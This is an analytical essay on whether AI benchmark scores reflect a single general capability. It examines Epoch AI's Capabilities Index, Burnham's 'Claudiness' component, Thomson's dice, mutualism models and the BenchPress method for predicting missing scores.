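The index can't correct for training aimed at the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that the approach inherits the limitations of benchmarks and that "model developers can optimize for high performance on certain benchmarks", which makes some models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI adds that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may do this more, so the estimate of about four months could understate their lag. Developers may also publish only their best results. To address this, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable.

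Ho and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such training. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had published a score on it. This group includes GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, but not WeirdML, GeoBench or a benchmark built on the factory game Factorio. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group.

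If developers had been inflating their scores, models would look more capable on the optimized-for group of benchmarks. They did look more capable, but only by 0.12 units on the original scale. The best models improved by an average of 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced gaps this large fairly often, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37 depending on the reference benchmark.

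This looks like good news for the benchmarks, but the test has a blind spot. Suppose that practice raises every model's effective capability on the optimized-for benchmarks by the same amount, d. The exponent in the formula then contains

α(C + d − D) = α(C − (D − d))

If practice helps all models equally, their scores look the same as those of unpractised models taking an easier test. The fit therefore lowers the estimated difficulty of the practised benchmarks and leaves the estimated capabilities unchanged. Only practice that helped some models more than others could have produced a gap. The big companies probably all train for roughly the same tests with roughly the same success, in which case the method would find no gap.

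Publishing a score is also a crude sign of training for a test, since a company can train a model on similar tasks without reporting a result. So the finding makes it less likely that a few companies are gaming a few famous benchmarks, but it has little bearing on Burnham's idea that developers improve many separate abilities together.

### Whether a point is always the same size

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this in his August 2026 essay, arguing that the logistic function determines how large the differences are and that researchers chose this function by convention. He accepts the arbitrary anchors, since Celsius also has an arbitrary zero and still measures differences in temperature properly.

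As a check, Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fitted equally well, accounting for 86.8% of the variance against 86.4% for the S-curve, so the data do not favour either. The choice still affects estimates of how much a model has improved. If one model goes from 50% to 60% on a benchmark and another goes from 85% to 95%, their gains in capability are equal under the straight line, but the second gain is three times as large under the S-curve.

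Lewis calls the choice of curve a fairly minor issue for the broad picture, because models' ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their simple ranks. The choice matters more for claims about the size of particular jumps. In a version of the fit that included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.61 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 0.99, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the steady release of models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step feel smaller, or that the older estimates were unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the intervals come from the modelling assumptions and need not match people's impressions.

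His more serious objection is that people choose benchmarks in response to the models. A benchmark is useful when it separates the current models from one another, so researchers keep writing new ones that do. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in late 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Adding many tests of what the newest models do best gives those skills more weight in the general scale, so progress will seem faster than it would on a fixed set of tests.

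This bears on one of the index's best-known results, Epoch AI's estimate that growth in the top ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for the leading reasoning models and 6 for the leading non-reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which is what he would expect if the scale had tilted. He also notes that WeirdML, a single benchmark that can't tilt in this way, showed no acceleration. But he calls the evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case the fit already accounts for their steeper slopes and the acceleration is real.

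The replies to the essay were mostly friendly, and one commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with the author. Another objected that even temperature is less straightforward than he suggests, since thermometers that use different physical effects agree only at the points where somebody has calibrated them to agree. This commenter thought engineers could manage with imperfect scales as long as they kept checking whether the scale predicts the outcomes they care about. That is a sensible standard for ECI too. One such outcome is the length of tasks that models can complete, where a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling when the index was launched.

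The missing unit matters little to the question of whether models have a general ability. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlation is 0.73 whatever curve Epoch uses. The tilting argument also assumes that models differ in more than one way, since a scale with only one dimension to measure couldn't tilt towards another.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious concern. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, but it can only choose from tests that people thought worth building. What "general" means in practice also depends on the mix. Ho and colleagues think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and they point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index. Few people would keep running models on a task where newer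 models did no better than old ones. If such tasks tend to drop out, the remaining benchmarks will be those whose scores rise together, and their correlations will overstate how general the progress has been.

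## The second component in Epoch's data and two explanations of the first

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number, so it can't show what a second number would measure. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in November 2025 by running a principal component analysis on the scores behind the index. He kept benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had scores at several reasoning settings, which control how long it works on a problem before answering, he used the best score.

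The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it is close to a plain average of the tests. The twelve largest weights ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark.

The first component explains half of the variance, which is less than the earlier factor analyses found. If Burnham standardised the scores, the average correlation between his benchmarks must be below 0.5, whereas Epoch AI's median for a smaller set was 0.73. One likely reason is that models with eight scores on recent benchmarks are mostly recent, so they are closer together in ability. His set also included tests of video understanding and computer use, none of which are among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights.

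These tests dominate the second component:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carries out office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
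| VPCT | Predicts physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model ranks high on this component if it does better on the first four tests, and worse on the last three, than its general level would suggest. The first four are "agentic", meaning the model takes many steps on its own to finish a task. Burnham thought the pattern looked like skill at agentic tasks combined with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-ranked models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so the component describes OpenAI's profile as much as Anthropic's.

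### What filling the gaps does to the pattern

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Burnham filled in each missing score using the five models with the most similar scores on other tests. He averaged those models' scores on the test in question, giving more weight to the more similar models. Before averaging, he transformed the scores to stretch differences near 0% and 100%.

Filling in missing scores this way probably makes the first component look stronger. A filled-in score comes from models that did similarly on other tests, so it loses much of the variation that would have been specific to the missing score. Suppose that two tests, each with a variance of 1, correlate at 0.5. Every model has taken the first test, but only half have taken the second. Each gap is filled with the average second-test score of five models that did equally well on the first test. The filled-in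 scores have a variance of 0.40, of which 0.25 is predicted by the first test and 0.75/5 = 0.15 is left over from the five models' individual differences. The variance of all the second-test scores, real and filled-in, falls to 0.70, but their covariance with the first-test scores stays at 0.5, so the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.5/√0.70, or about 0.60.

If the two tests were unrelated, the neighbours' average would also be unrelated to the first test, so filling the gaps can't produce a general factor except by chance in a small sample. Filling them could even weaken the pattern. Researchers seldom run an old, weak model on a hard new benchmark, so the nearest models that have taken it are usually stronger. The old model then gets a score that is too high, which shrinks the differences between models.

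Krakauer analysed 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, so he had no missing scores to fill in. His first component accounted for 90% of the variance. That figure is high partly because he used only five benchmarks and his models differed a lot in ability. But his result shows that a dominant first component doesn't depend on Burnham's procedure.

The evidence for the second component is weaker. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so filling in missing scores from similar models can make Anthropic's profile look more consistent than it is. Burnham compared the components with those in random data of the same shape and found that the second was borderline significant and that the components after it looked like noise. Unless the random data had the same gaps and he filled them in the same way, that comparison overstated the second component's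 significance.

Even so, other evidence suggests that Claudiness is real. Ho and colleagues had already found that some Claude models did better on coding and worse on images than the index predicted. Krakauer's second component, which explained about 7% of the variance, contrasted coding and school mathematics with harder mathematics and science, though it was also too small to distinguish from noise.

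The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fitted four abilities to each model instead of one, and one of the four was agentic skill. The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit much better. However, only 6% of the cells in its table had scores, and repeated runs found different abilities until the researchers added assumptions about which test-takers should be better than others. The table also included human test-takers, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI models, so some of the improvement may come from including them.

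### One ability or many

Burnham described two possible worlds that would explain the first component. In the "deep" world, developers can only raise a single underlying ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes completely separate work to improve, and developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things.

The history of AI has examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Language models learned to predict the next word of largely unsorted text, then beat specialised systems on one language task after another without anyone building a separate skill for each.

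Benchmark scores look nearly the same in either world, as Burnham acknowledges. The earlier example of companies that differ mainly in effort can be written as a formula. Let Eᵢ be the overall effort that a company puts into model i, and let Sᵢⱼ be the model's separate skill at test j, which is independent of effort and of its skill at every other test. The score is

xᵢⱼ = Eᵢ + Sᵢⱼ

Two tests have only effort in common, so their covariance is Var(E). Each test has a variance of Var(E) + Var(S), and the correlation between any two is therefore

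r = Var(E) / (Var(E) + Var(S))

If effort (E) has a variance of 2.7 and skill has a variance of 1, the correlation is 2.7/3.7, or about 0.73, which matches Epoch AI's median. The correlations, components and residuals would all be the same if E stood for general ability instead, so the scores alone can't show whether E is effort or general ability.

The model can also include a third term in each score, independent of the other two, for the work a company puts into a whole subject such as mathematics or coding. Tests in different subjects then share only overall effort, while tests in the same subject also share the subject term. Taken at face value, Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.68 across categories and 0.79 within them imply that overall effort accounts for 68% of the variance, subjects for 11% and single tests for 21%. The 11% could reflect how companies divide their budgets, but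 it could equally reflect real abilities in mathematics or coding that are narrower than general ability.

If a company works on one skill and leaves the others alone, only that skill improves in the contingent world, while all of them improve in the deep world. Burnham sees Claudiness as a rough test of this. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He takes this as "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world.

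Claudiness can only be a bit of evidence, because the second component is uncorrelated with the first by construction. If coding practice made Claude better at everything, that gain would appear in the first component. Claudiness reflects whatever gains from Anthropic's coding work stayed within agentic tasks, and it doesn't measure how much spread to other subjects. It does rule out a pure deep world, in which developers can change nothing except general ability, but few people would defend that view. Even Spearman, who believed in a general factor, gave each test a specific factor of its own.

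If every skill needs separate work, as on the contingent explanation, companies with different priorities should produce models with many different profiles. But Burnham found only one borderline component beyond the first. The explanation therefore needs the further assumption that companies divide their effort in very similar ways, which is plausible when they compete for the same customers and publish results on the same tests.

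Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent world. A company would have less reason to buy separate training environments for law and accounting if practice in one improved the other. But he allows that reinforcement learning may generalise very well even though companies are buying all this data. In the contingent world, he expects models to keep improving in all areas as long as funding lasts, but "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

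### Thomson's dice

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for more than a century. Spearman noticed that in tables of correlations between tests, the numbers in any two columns often stayed in a constant ratio, apart from sampling error. He thought that only a general factor could produce this "hierarchy". Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to produce the same pattern without a general factor.

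In his experiment, a boy's score on a test was the total of a certain set of dice, and some dice counted in more than one test. If two tests contain n₁ and n₂ dice and share c of them, their correlation is

r = c / √(n₁n₂)

One pair of tests contained 20 and 21 dice and shared 5, so the expected correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson used 145 dice across all ten tests. Of these, 109 counted in only one test and the other 36 counted in two to five. No die counted in more than half of the tests, so nothing resembled a general factor.

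Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. They then applied Spearman's check, which measures how closely the columns of the table agree and should give about 1 if there is a general factor. It gave an average of 1.04, as a correction for sampling error can push the figure above 1. Thomson also calculated a second table that did contain a general factor. The two tables differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling them apart would take more than a thousand boys.

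Thomson had chosen the arrangement of the dice carefully, and he agreed that it wasn't random. He argued that Spearman's check would wrongly find a general factor in it. He warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, since the mathematics left this "an entirely open question".

In AI models, the dice might be small abilities such as keeping track of a long set of instructions or spotting an arithmetic slip, each useful on several benchmarks. But Thomson's arrangement can't produce correlations as strong as those between AI benchmarks. His ten tests correlate at less than 0.2 on average. Rearranging the dice could raise that average to at most 4/9, or 0.44, because a die that counts in at most five tests links each of them to at most four of the other nine. To reach 0.73, a typical die would have to count in seven or eight of the ten tests.

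That limit applies only if the small abilities vary independently. If a company's effort raises them all together, as in the effort model, each ability can be as narrow as one likes. So correlations of 0.73 require either abilities that help on most benchmarks or something outside the abilities that makes them rise together. (In Burnham's own set, where the average correlation is probably below 0.5, abilities that each help on about half of the benchmarks could be enough.)

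### How defenders of a general factor reply

Thomson later dropped the careful arrangement and supposed instead that the mind contains a large pool of "bonds", small unspecified units, and that each test draws on a random fraction of them. If two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the pool, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). Two tests that each draw on 73% of the bonds would correlate at 0.73.

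In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman against this version. He argues that a bond that can help on any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson had only divided the general factor into small parts. He adds that the fractions play the same role in Thomson's formula as the loadings in Spearman's.

This reply works well when the overlap is large, because someone who thinks a model has thousands of small abilities, most of which help on most tests, has accepted much of what people mean by a general ability. The reply works less well against the 1916 dice example, where no die counted in more than half of the tests.

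The psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen objected on the basis of data. Some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, though under the bonds theory they should draw on few bonds. Tests that look unrelated sometimes correlate more strongly than tests that look alike, such as repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating one backwards. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and leave others intact, whereas it should harm several abilities if their bonds overlap.

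The second objection has a parallel in the AI data. Benchmarks in different subjects presumably have fewer small abilities in common than benchmarks in the same subject, yet they correlate nearly as strongly. A company's overall effort would explain that as easily as a general ability would.

Defenders also point out, as Krakauer notes, that general factors from independently designed sets of human tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that the general factor predicts school results, job performance and health. These findings make it hard to dismiss the factor as an accident of one set of tests, but they don't prove that it has a single cause, because the sum of many useful abilities would also be stable and predict a great deal.

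According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), the main weakness of the causal view is that researchers have not agreed on what the general factor is after a century of work. For AI models, researchers can at least name candidates. Krakauer suggests that a shared architecture or training objective would count as a common mechanism, whereas shared training text would be closer to a statistical explanation. Another candidate is the length of text over which a model can reason coherently, which Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions. If that length limited performance on most benchmarks, increasing it would raise scores in many fields without separate work on each.

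### Abilities that help one another grow

Burnham's two worlds leave out a possibility that psychologists have worked out in detail. Abilities may start out separate and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A better memory helps a child to learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make the memory more effective. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, called this mutualism and adapted equations that biologists use for populations of species:

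dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level in ability i, and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The sum runs over all the other abilities.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and compared three cases. In the first, each person's 16 limits K were independent and the abilities didn't help one another (M = 0). The final abilities had correlations close to 0. In the second, the limits correlated at 0.5, as if they had a common cause, and the abilities also correlated at 0.5. In the third, the limits were independent again, but the abilities helped one another (every M was 0.05). Their correlations were also close to 0.5, and a model with a single factor fitted the data well.

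The result follows from the point at which growth stops. Setting the equation to zero gives xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. With 16 abilities and every M at 0.05, the solution is

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

The abilities correlate at about 0.51 because each contains the same sum. But the sum isn't a single ability, and one person may have a high sum because of an excellent memory and another because of a talent for language. The correlations are very sensitive to the amount of help, M. Raising M from 0.05 to about 0.056 would increase them to 0.73, and at about 0.067 the abilities would grow without limit.

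Applied to AI, mutualism would mean that a model has many abilities and no single one behind them, but that training in coding still helps with mathematics. Sutskever's charge of narrow skills would then be partly wrong even if the deep explanation were wrong too. The explanations can all produce the same correlations, but they predict different results if a developer works only on coding:

| Explanation | Effect on coding | Effect on mathematics |
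|---|---|---|
| One general ability (deep) | Improves | Improves as well |
| Separate skills (contingent) | Improves | No change |
| Overlapping small abilities (Thomson) | Improves | Improves if it uses the same small abilities |
| Mutualism, with M = 0.05 | Rises by 1.14 for each point added to its limit | Rises by 0.19 |

The evidence for mutualism in people is mixed. If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because improving one improves others, the general factor should become stronger as children grow up. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, looked for this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of the increase came from differences in how many tests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, though he acknowledged important limitations.

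*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) tested the idea more directly by measuring 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retesting 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a general factor did. The two studies used different age groups and methods, so both may be right.

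A few results from AI models suggest that at least some skills transfer. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, although developers probably never trained them on it. Models also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they write large programs from scratch. These results are evidence against the idea that every skill needs entirely separate work, but they fit mutualism, overlapping abilities and a single general ability about equally well. Burnham still considered the cause of the correlations an open question in August 2026.

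### How Claude's profile has changed

If Claudiness comes from Anthropic's choices, it should change when those choices do. Epoch AI now tracks this with separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but estimate a model's capability only from its scores in one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but worse than that model on other things.

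Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that Claude models still did better in software engineering than their general index would suggest, as they had across most generations, including recent ones. Their mathematics index had usually been lower than their general index, but the gap was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The exact size of these gaps means little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are the fixed points of every scale, so neither can show a gap in any field, although Burnham's analysis put them at opposite ends of the Claudiness component. The general index also includes the mathematics and software benchmarks, which makes every gap look smaller than it would in a comparison with other fields alone. A difference of one point is also much smaller than the uncertainty in a typical model's index. The change from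 one Claude generation to the next is more informative, because the same conventions apply to every generation.

A month later, Claude was ahead on one of the tests where it had been weak. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of a revised FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. Epoch AI puts Fable 5 less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro on the general index, so its lead on these problems is larger than the difference in general capability would suggest.

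On the contingent explanation, Anthropic decided to work on mathematics and Claude's scores rose as a result, while continued work on coding kept Claude ahead there. On the deep explanation, Claude's general ability rose enough for it to do hard mathematics. Its lasting advantage in software then needs a separate cause, such as extra practice. Mutualism allows for both, since years of work on coding could have helped with mathematics after a delay.

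The contingent explanation accounts for the change in Claude's profile most simply, because a rise in general ability alone should have improved Claude's mathematics no more than its index predicted. But this shows only that some of the improvement was specific to mathematics. To find out how much came from general ability, researchers would need to know what Anthropic changed in training between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, and how the model would have done on Tier 4 without any new mathematical material.

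## Predicting a model's missing scores from a few known ones

If models differ mainly along one or two dimensions, a few of a model's scores should be enough to predict the others. Predicting unknown scores is a harder test of this idea than fitting a factor to known ones, because the predictions can be wrong. It is also useful, since running many benchmarks on a new model can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

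Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tried an early version of this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 base models (pre-trained only) on eight common benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. They then used components like these to predict how well models would do as agents, and accurately predicted GPT-4's results from a fit to weaker models. Kearns later compared this approach with his own. It needs nearly complete scores on a fixed set of benchmarks, which recent models don't have.

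Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, dropped that requirement. The two Microsoft researchers gathered published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and asked whether any subset of a model's scores could predict the rest. Of the 11,172 cells in their table, 2,604 (23.3%) contain a score, an average of 31 per model, even after they removed models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8.

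### Two tests for the number of dimensions

Zeng and Papailiopoulos concluded that the table has a rank of approximately 2, meaning that two numbers per model largely determine its scores.

To test this, they hid some of the known scores, predicted them using different numbers of factors and compared the predictions with the real scores. Using too few factors misses real differences between models, while using too many fits noise in the known scores and makes the predictions worse. The error was lowest with two factors. To check that the method wasn't just copying from near-identical models, they also took the 17 newest models and predicted the rest of each one's scores from two thirds of its own scores and the scores of older models. Two factors still did best on transformed scores, but one, two and three factors did about equally well on raw scores.

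This test finds how many factors the data can support, but models may differ in more ways than that. A third factor improves predictions only if there are enough scores to estimate it, and 31 per model isn't many.

The other test used smaller tables with no gaps. In each of them, two factors accounted for more than 90% of the variance:

| Benchmarks | Models with scores on all of them | One factor | Two factors |
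|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

The tables with more benchmarks have very few models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, however many benchmarks there are, so the two largest factors would account for at least 40% of the variance even if the scores had no pattern. In every table, one factor accounts for most of the variance, and the second adds only 6 to 13 percentage points. The result is therefore closer to the earlier findings of a single general factor than "rank 2" suggests.

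### How the method works

The prediction method, BenchPress, starts by transforming each percentage score s into its logit, log(s/(100 − s)). This reverses the S-curve in Epoch's index, so going from 50% to 55% moves the logit by 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% moves it by 0.75. The method then standardises the scores on each benchmark and predicts each missing one as

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

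The offsets reflect how far the model's known scores and the benchmark's known scores are from the overall average. The part in brackets is the two-factor correction, in which each model has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has two weights, v₁ and v₂. BenchPress fits the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' weights fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps with a penalty on large values. Finally, it converts the predictions back to percentages.

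Suppose a benchmark's logits have an average of 0 (a score of 50%) and a standard deviation of 1, and a model usually scores 0.8 standard deviations above average. The offsets alone predict a score of 69%. If the correction adds 0.3 because the model is good at this kind of task, the prediction rises to 75%.

Each model also has its own offset, so BenchPress actually uses three numbers per model. The rank-2 claim comes from the tests above, which didn't use separate model offsets.

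### How accurate the predictions are

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Predicting the benchmark's average for every model gave an error of about 10 points, and using only the model's average strength gave about 8. A model's overall level is therefore not enough for a good prediction, at least when measured as a plain average of its known scores. A fitted single factor does better than a plain average, but the best single-factor method in the comparison still had a median error of 9.8% of the true score, against 7.8% for BenchPress.

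The researchers also looked for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest. They chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a cheaper set of five. Both figures somewhat understate the error, because the researchers chose the benchmarks and measured the error using the same scores. They also counted the known scores as predictions with zero error, and these could make up as much as 16% of the total.

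A more realistic test covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. BenchPress predicted each model's missing scores using only the scores of models that were already out and a few randomly chosen scores of the new model. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The zeros lower the last figure a lot. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores in the table. When ten of them are known, ten of its 21 errors are zero by definition, so its median error of 0.5 points is the smallest error among the eleven predicted scores. The zeros matter less for the three models with the most scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose median errors with ten known scores were between 4.2 and 5.7 points.

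Errors of this size are acceptable for estimating roughly where a model ranks. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress put them in the right order 92% of the time. But its 90% intervals span about 27 points, which is too wide to separate models with similar scores.

### The two factors

All 133 benchmarks load on the first factor with the same sign. The loadings range from 0.042 to 0.097, and they would all be 0.087 if every benchmark counted equally. The method allows negative loadings, whereas the current version of Epoch's index assumes that all loadings share a sign. However, filled-in scores follow the two factors by construction, so a check on the reported scores alone is better evidence. In that check, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the general factor.

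The second factor has coding and long-document tests at one end and competition mathematics and agentic web search at the other. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is above GPT-5.5 on it. Four of the five models that score highest on it are Claude models, which resembles the "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's data, though the Claude end there included agentic tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that the factor may also relate to task preparation, meaning how much a model was trained on the kind of task in a benchmark. The age of the tests could also matter, because the mathematics end includes two contests from 2026 and the coding end consists mostly of older tests.

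### Which scores are hard to predict

BenchPress does worse on benchmarks where models' scores are widely spread, where few models have scores, or where no other benchmark gives similar results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the single best predictor of each benchmark. The weakest match was for a suite of safety tests, with a correlation of 0.62, followed by MRCR v1, a long-context test, at 0.68. Both also have some of the lowest loadings on the general factor, as does OmniDocBench, which tests document reading. These exceptions suggest that what the general factor measures helps less with safety and some document work.

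Most benchmarks seem to have a much closer match, with a median correlation of 0.97. But each match is the best of up to 132 candidates, and some pairs have only five models in common. With five models per pair, the best of 132 unrelated benchmarks would reach 0.97 by chance more than half the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos themselves point to a benchmark of professional tasks and one of web searches that correlate at 0.99 across five frontier models, and they don't consider the relationship meaningful.

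Scores are harder to predict for weaker models than for stronger ones, and for non-reasoning models than for reasoning models. Predictions also get worse if a model has few known scores or if no other model in the table has a similar pattern of scores. BenchPress is therefore poorly suited to models with an unusual mix of strengths, although those models would give researchers the best evidence on whether abilities can vary separately.

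When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted a benchmark score without using any other benchmark in the same category, such as a mathematics score without other mathematics tests, the error did not rise detectably. It did rise when they removed all benchmarks that correlated strongly with the target. Tests in other subjects can therefore replace those from the same category, which fits Epoch AI's finding that correlations across categories are nearly as high as those within them.

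### What accurate predictions can prove

Predictions like these don't show why the scores rise together. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes a method that predicts a model's remaining scores from its scores on a few benchmarks, using only the correlations between benchmarks. Anything that produces those correlations, including companies improving many separate skills at once, also makes the scores predictable.

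The earlier example of companies that differ mainly in effort, where every pair of tests correlates at r = 0.73, shows how far this goes. If K scores are known, the best linear prediction of another score accounts for this share of its variance:

K r² / (1 + (K − 1)r)

With 15 known scores, about half of what an average model in the BenchPress table has, the share of variance explained is 71%. The typical error is then 46% lower than it would be from always guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.71) is about 0.54. BenchPress cut the error by 54%, from about 10 points to 4.6. Predictions for the imaginary companies would match that reduction if their tests correlated at 0.80, even though practice in one skill would still do nothing for any other.

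Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check BenchPress's predictions only against published scores, so its accuracy on the 8,568 empty cells is unknown. About four fifths of the published scores came from the materials of the model's own developer, though another passage in the paper says that roughly half came from outside sources. If developers left out their models' bad results, BenchPress could be less accurate on the empty cells than on the hidden scores. Its success shows that the published benchmarks overlap a great deal, but not that a model will do well at work that no benchmark covers.

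Selective publication can't be the whole explanation, because predictions also work when researchers run the tests themselves. BenchPress had a median error of 2.87 points on scores from HELM, compared with 4.12 for guessing each benchmark's median. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 models on 163 tasks under a single framework. From a new model's answers to 16 questions, their method predicted its accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 points. The method used a general factor and three others, and it did better than a version with a single ability. The main analysis left out reasoning models. The tasks came from 27 existing benchmarks, so this study also shows overlap among tests rather than ability beyond them.

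### Models stronger than any seen before

People most want predictions for a new model that is better than all the others. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this case for a related problem in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. On 19 benchmarks, they compared 11 methods of predicting a model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. BenchPress instead predicts scores on some benchmarks from scores on others.

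They first divided the models at random into a group for fitting the methods and a group for testing them. They then fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 50 sampled questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the sampled questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
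| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Sample average with a statistical correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Low-rank completion, like BenchPress, assumes that a few dimensions account for the scores. It beat the plain average when the new models resembled the old ones. When the new models were stronger than the old ones, its error was more than three times as large as the plain average's, and only the corrected sample average still did better than the plain average.

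One likely reason is that weak models provide almost no information about the hardest questions. If none of them can answer a question, the fit can't relate it to other questions and will tend to predict that a stronger model fails it too. The poor results are therefore a problem with the method, not evidence against a general ability. But they mean that a pattern found among existing models may not hold for the next one.

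Predicting across benchmarks may be easier, since BenchPress did reasonably well on its 27 newer models. But newer models aren't always stronger, and those 27 include small ones such as GPT-5 nano. The researchers also left out the latest releases. Predictions for new models were worse when BenchPress learned from only the oldest third of the models than when it learned from the middle third.

Ruan and colleagues' successful prediction of GPT-4's performance on agent tasks is more encouraging, because GPT-4 was stronger than the models used in the fit and the tasks differed from the benchmarks used to predict them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that this older method suits such a case better than their own, although it did worse on their sparse table, with a median error of 5.9 points. The older method explicitly models how scores grow with capability, so it has a basis for predicting scores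 above the range of known models. But GPT-4 is a single model, and its success as an agent could have come from training on code, since Ruan and colleagues found that programming ability drove the agent scores.

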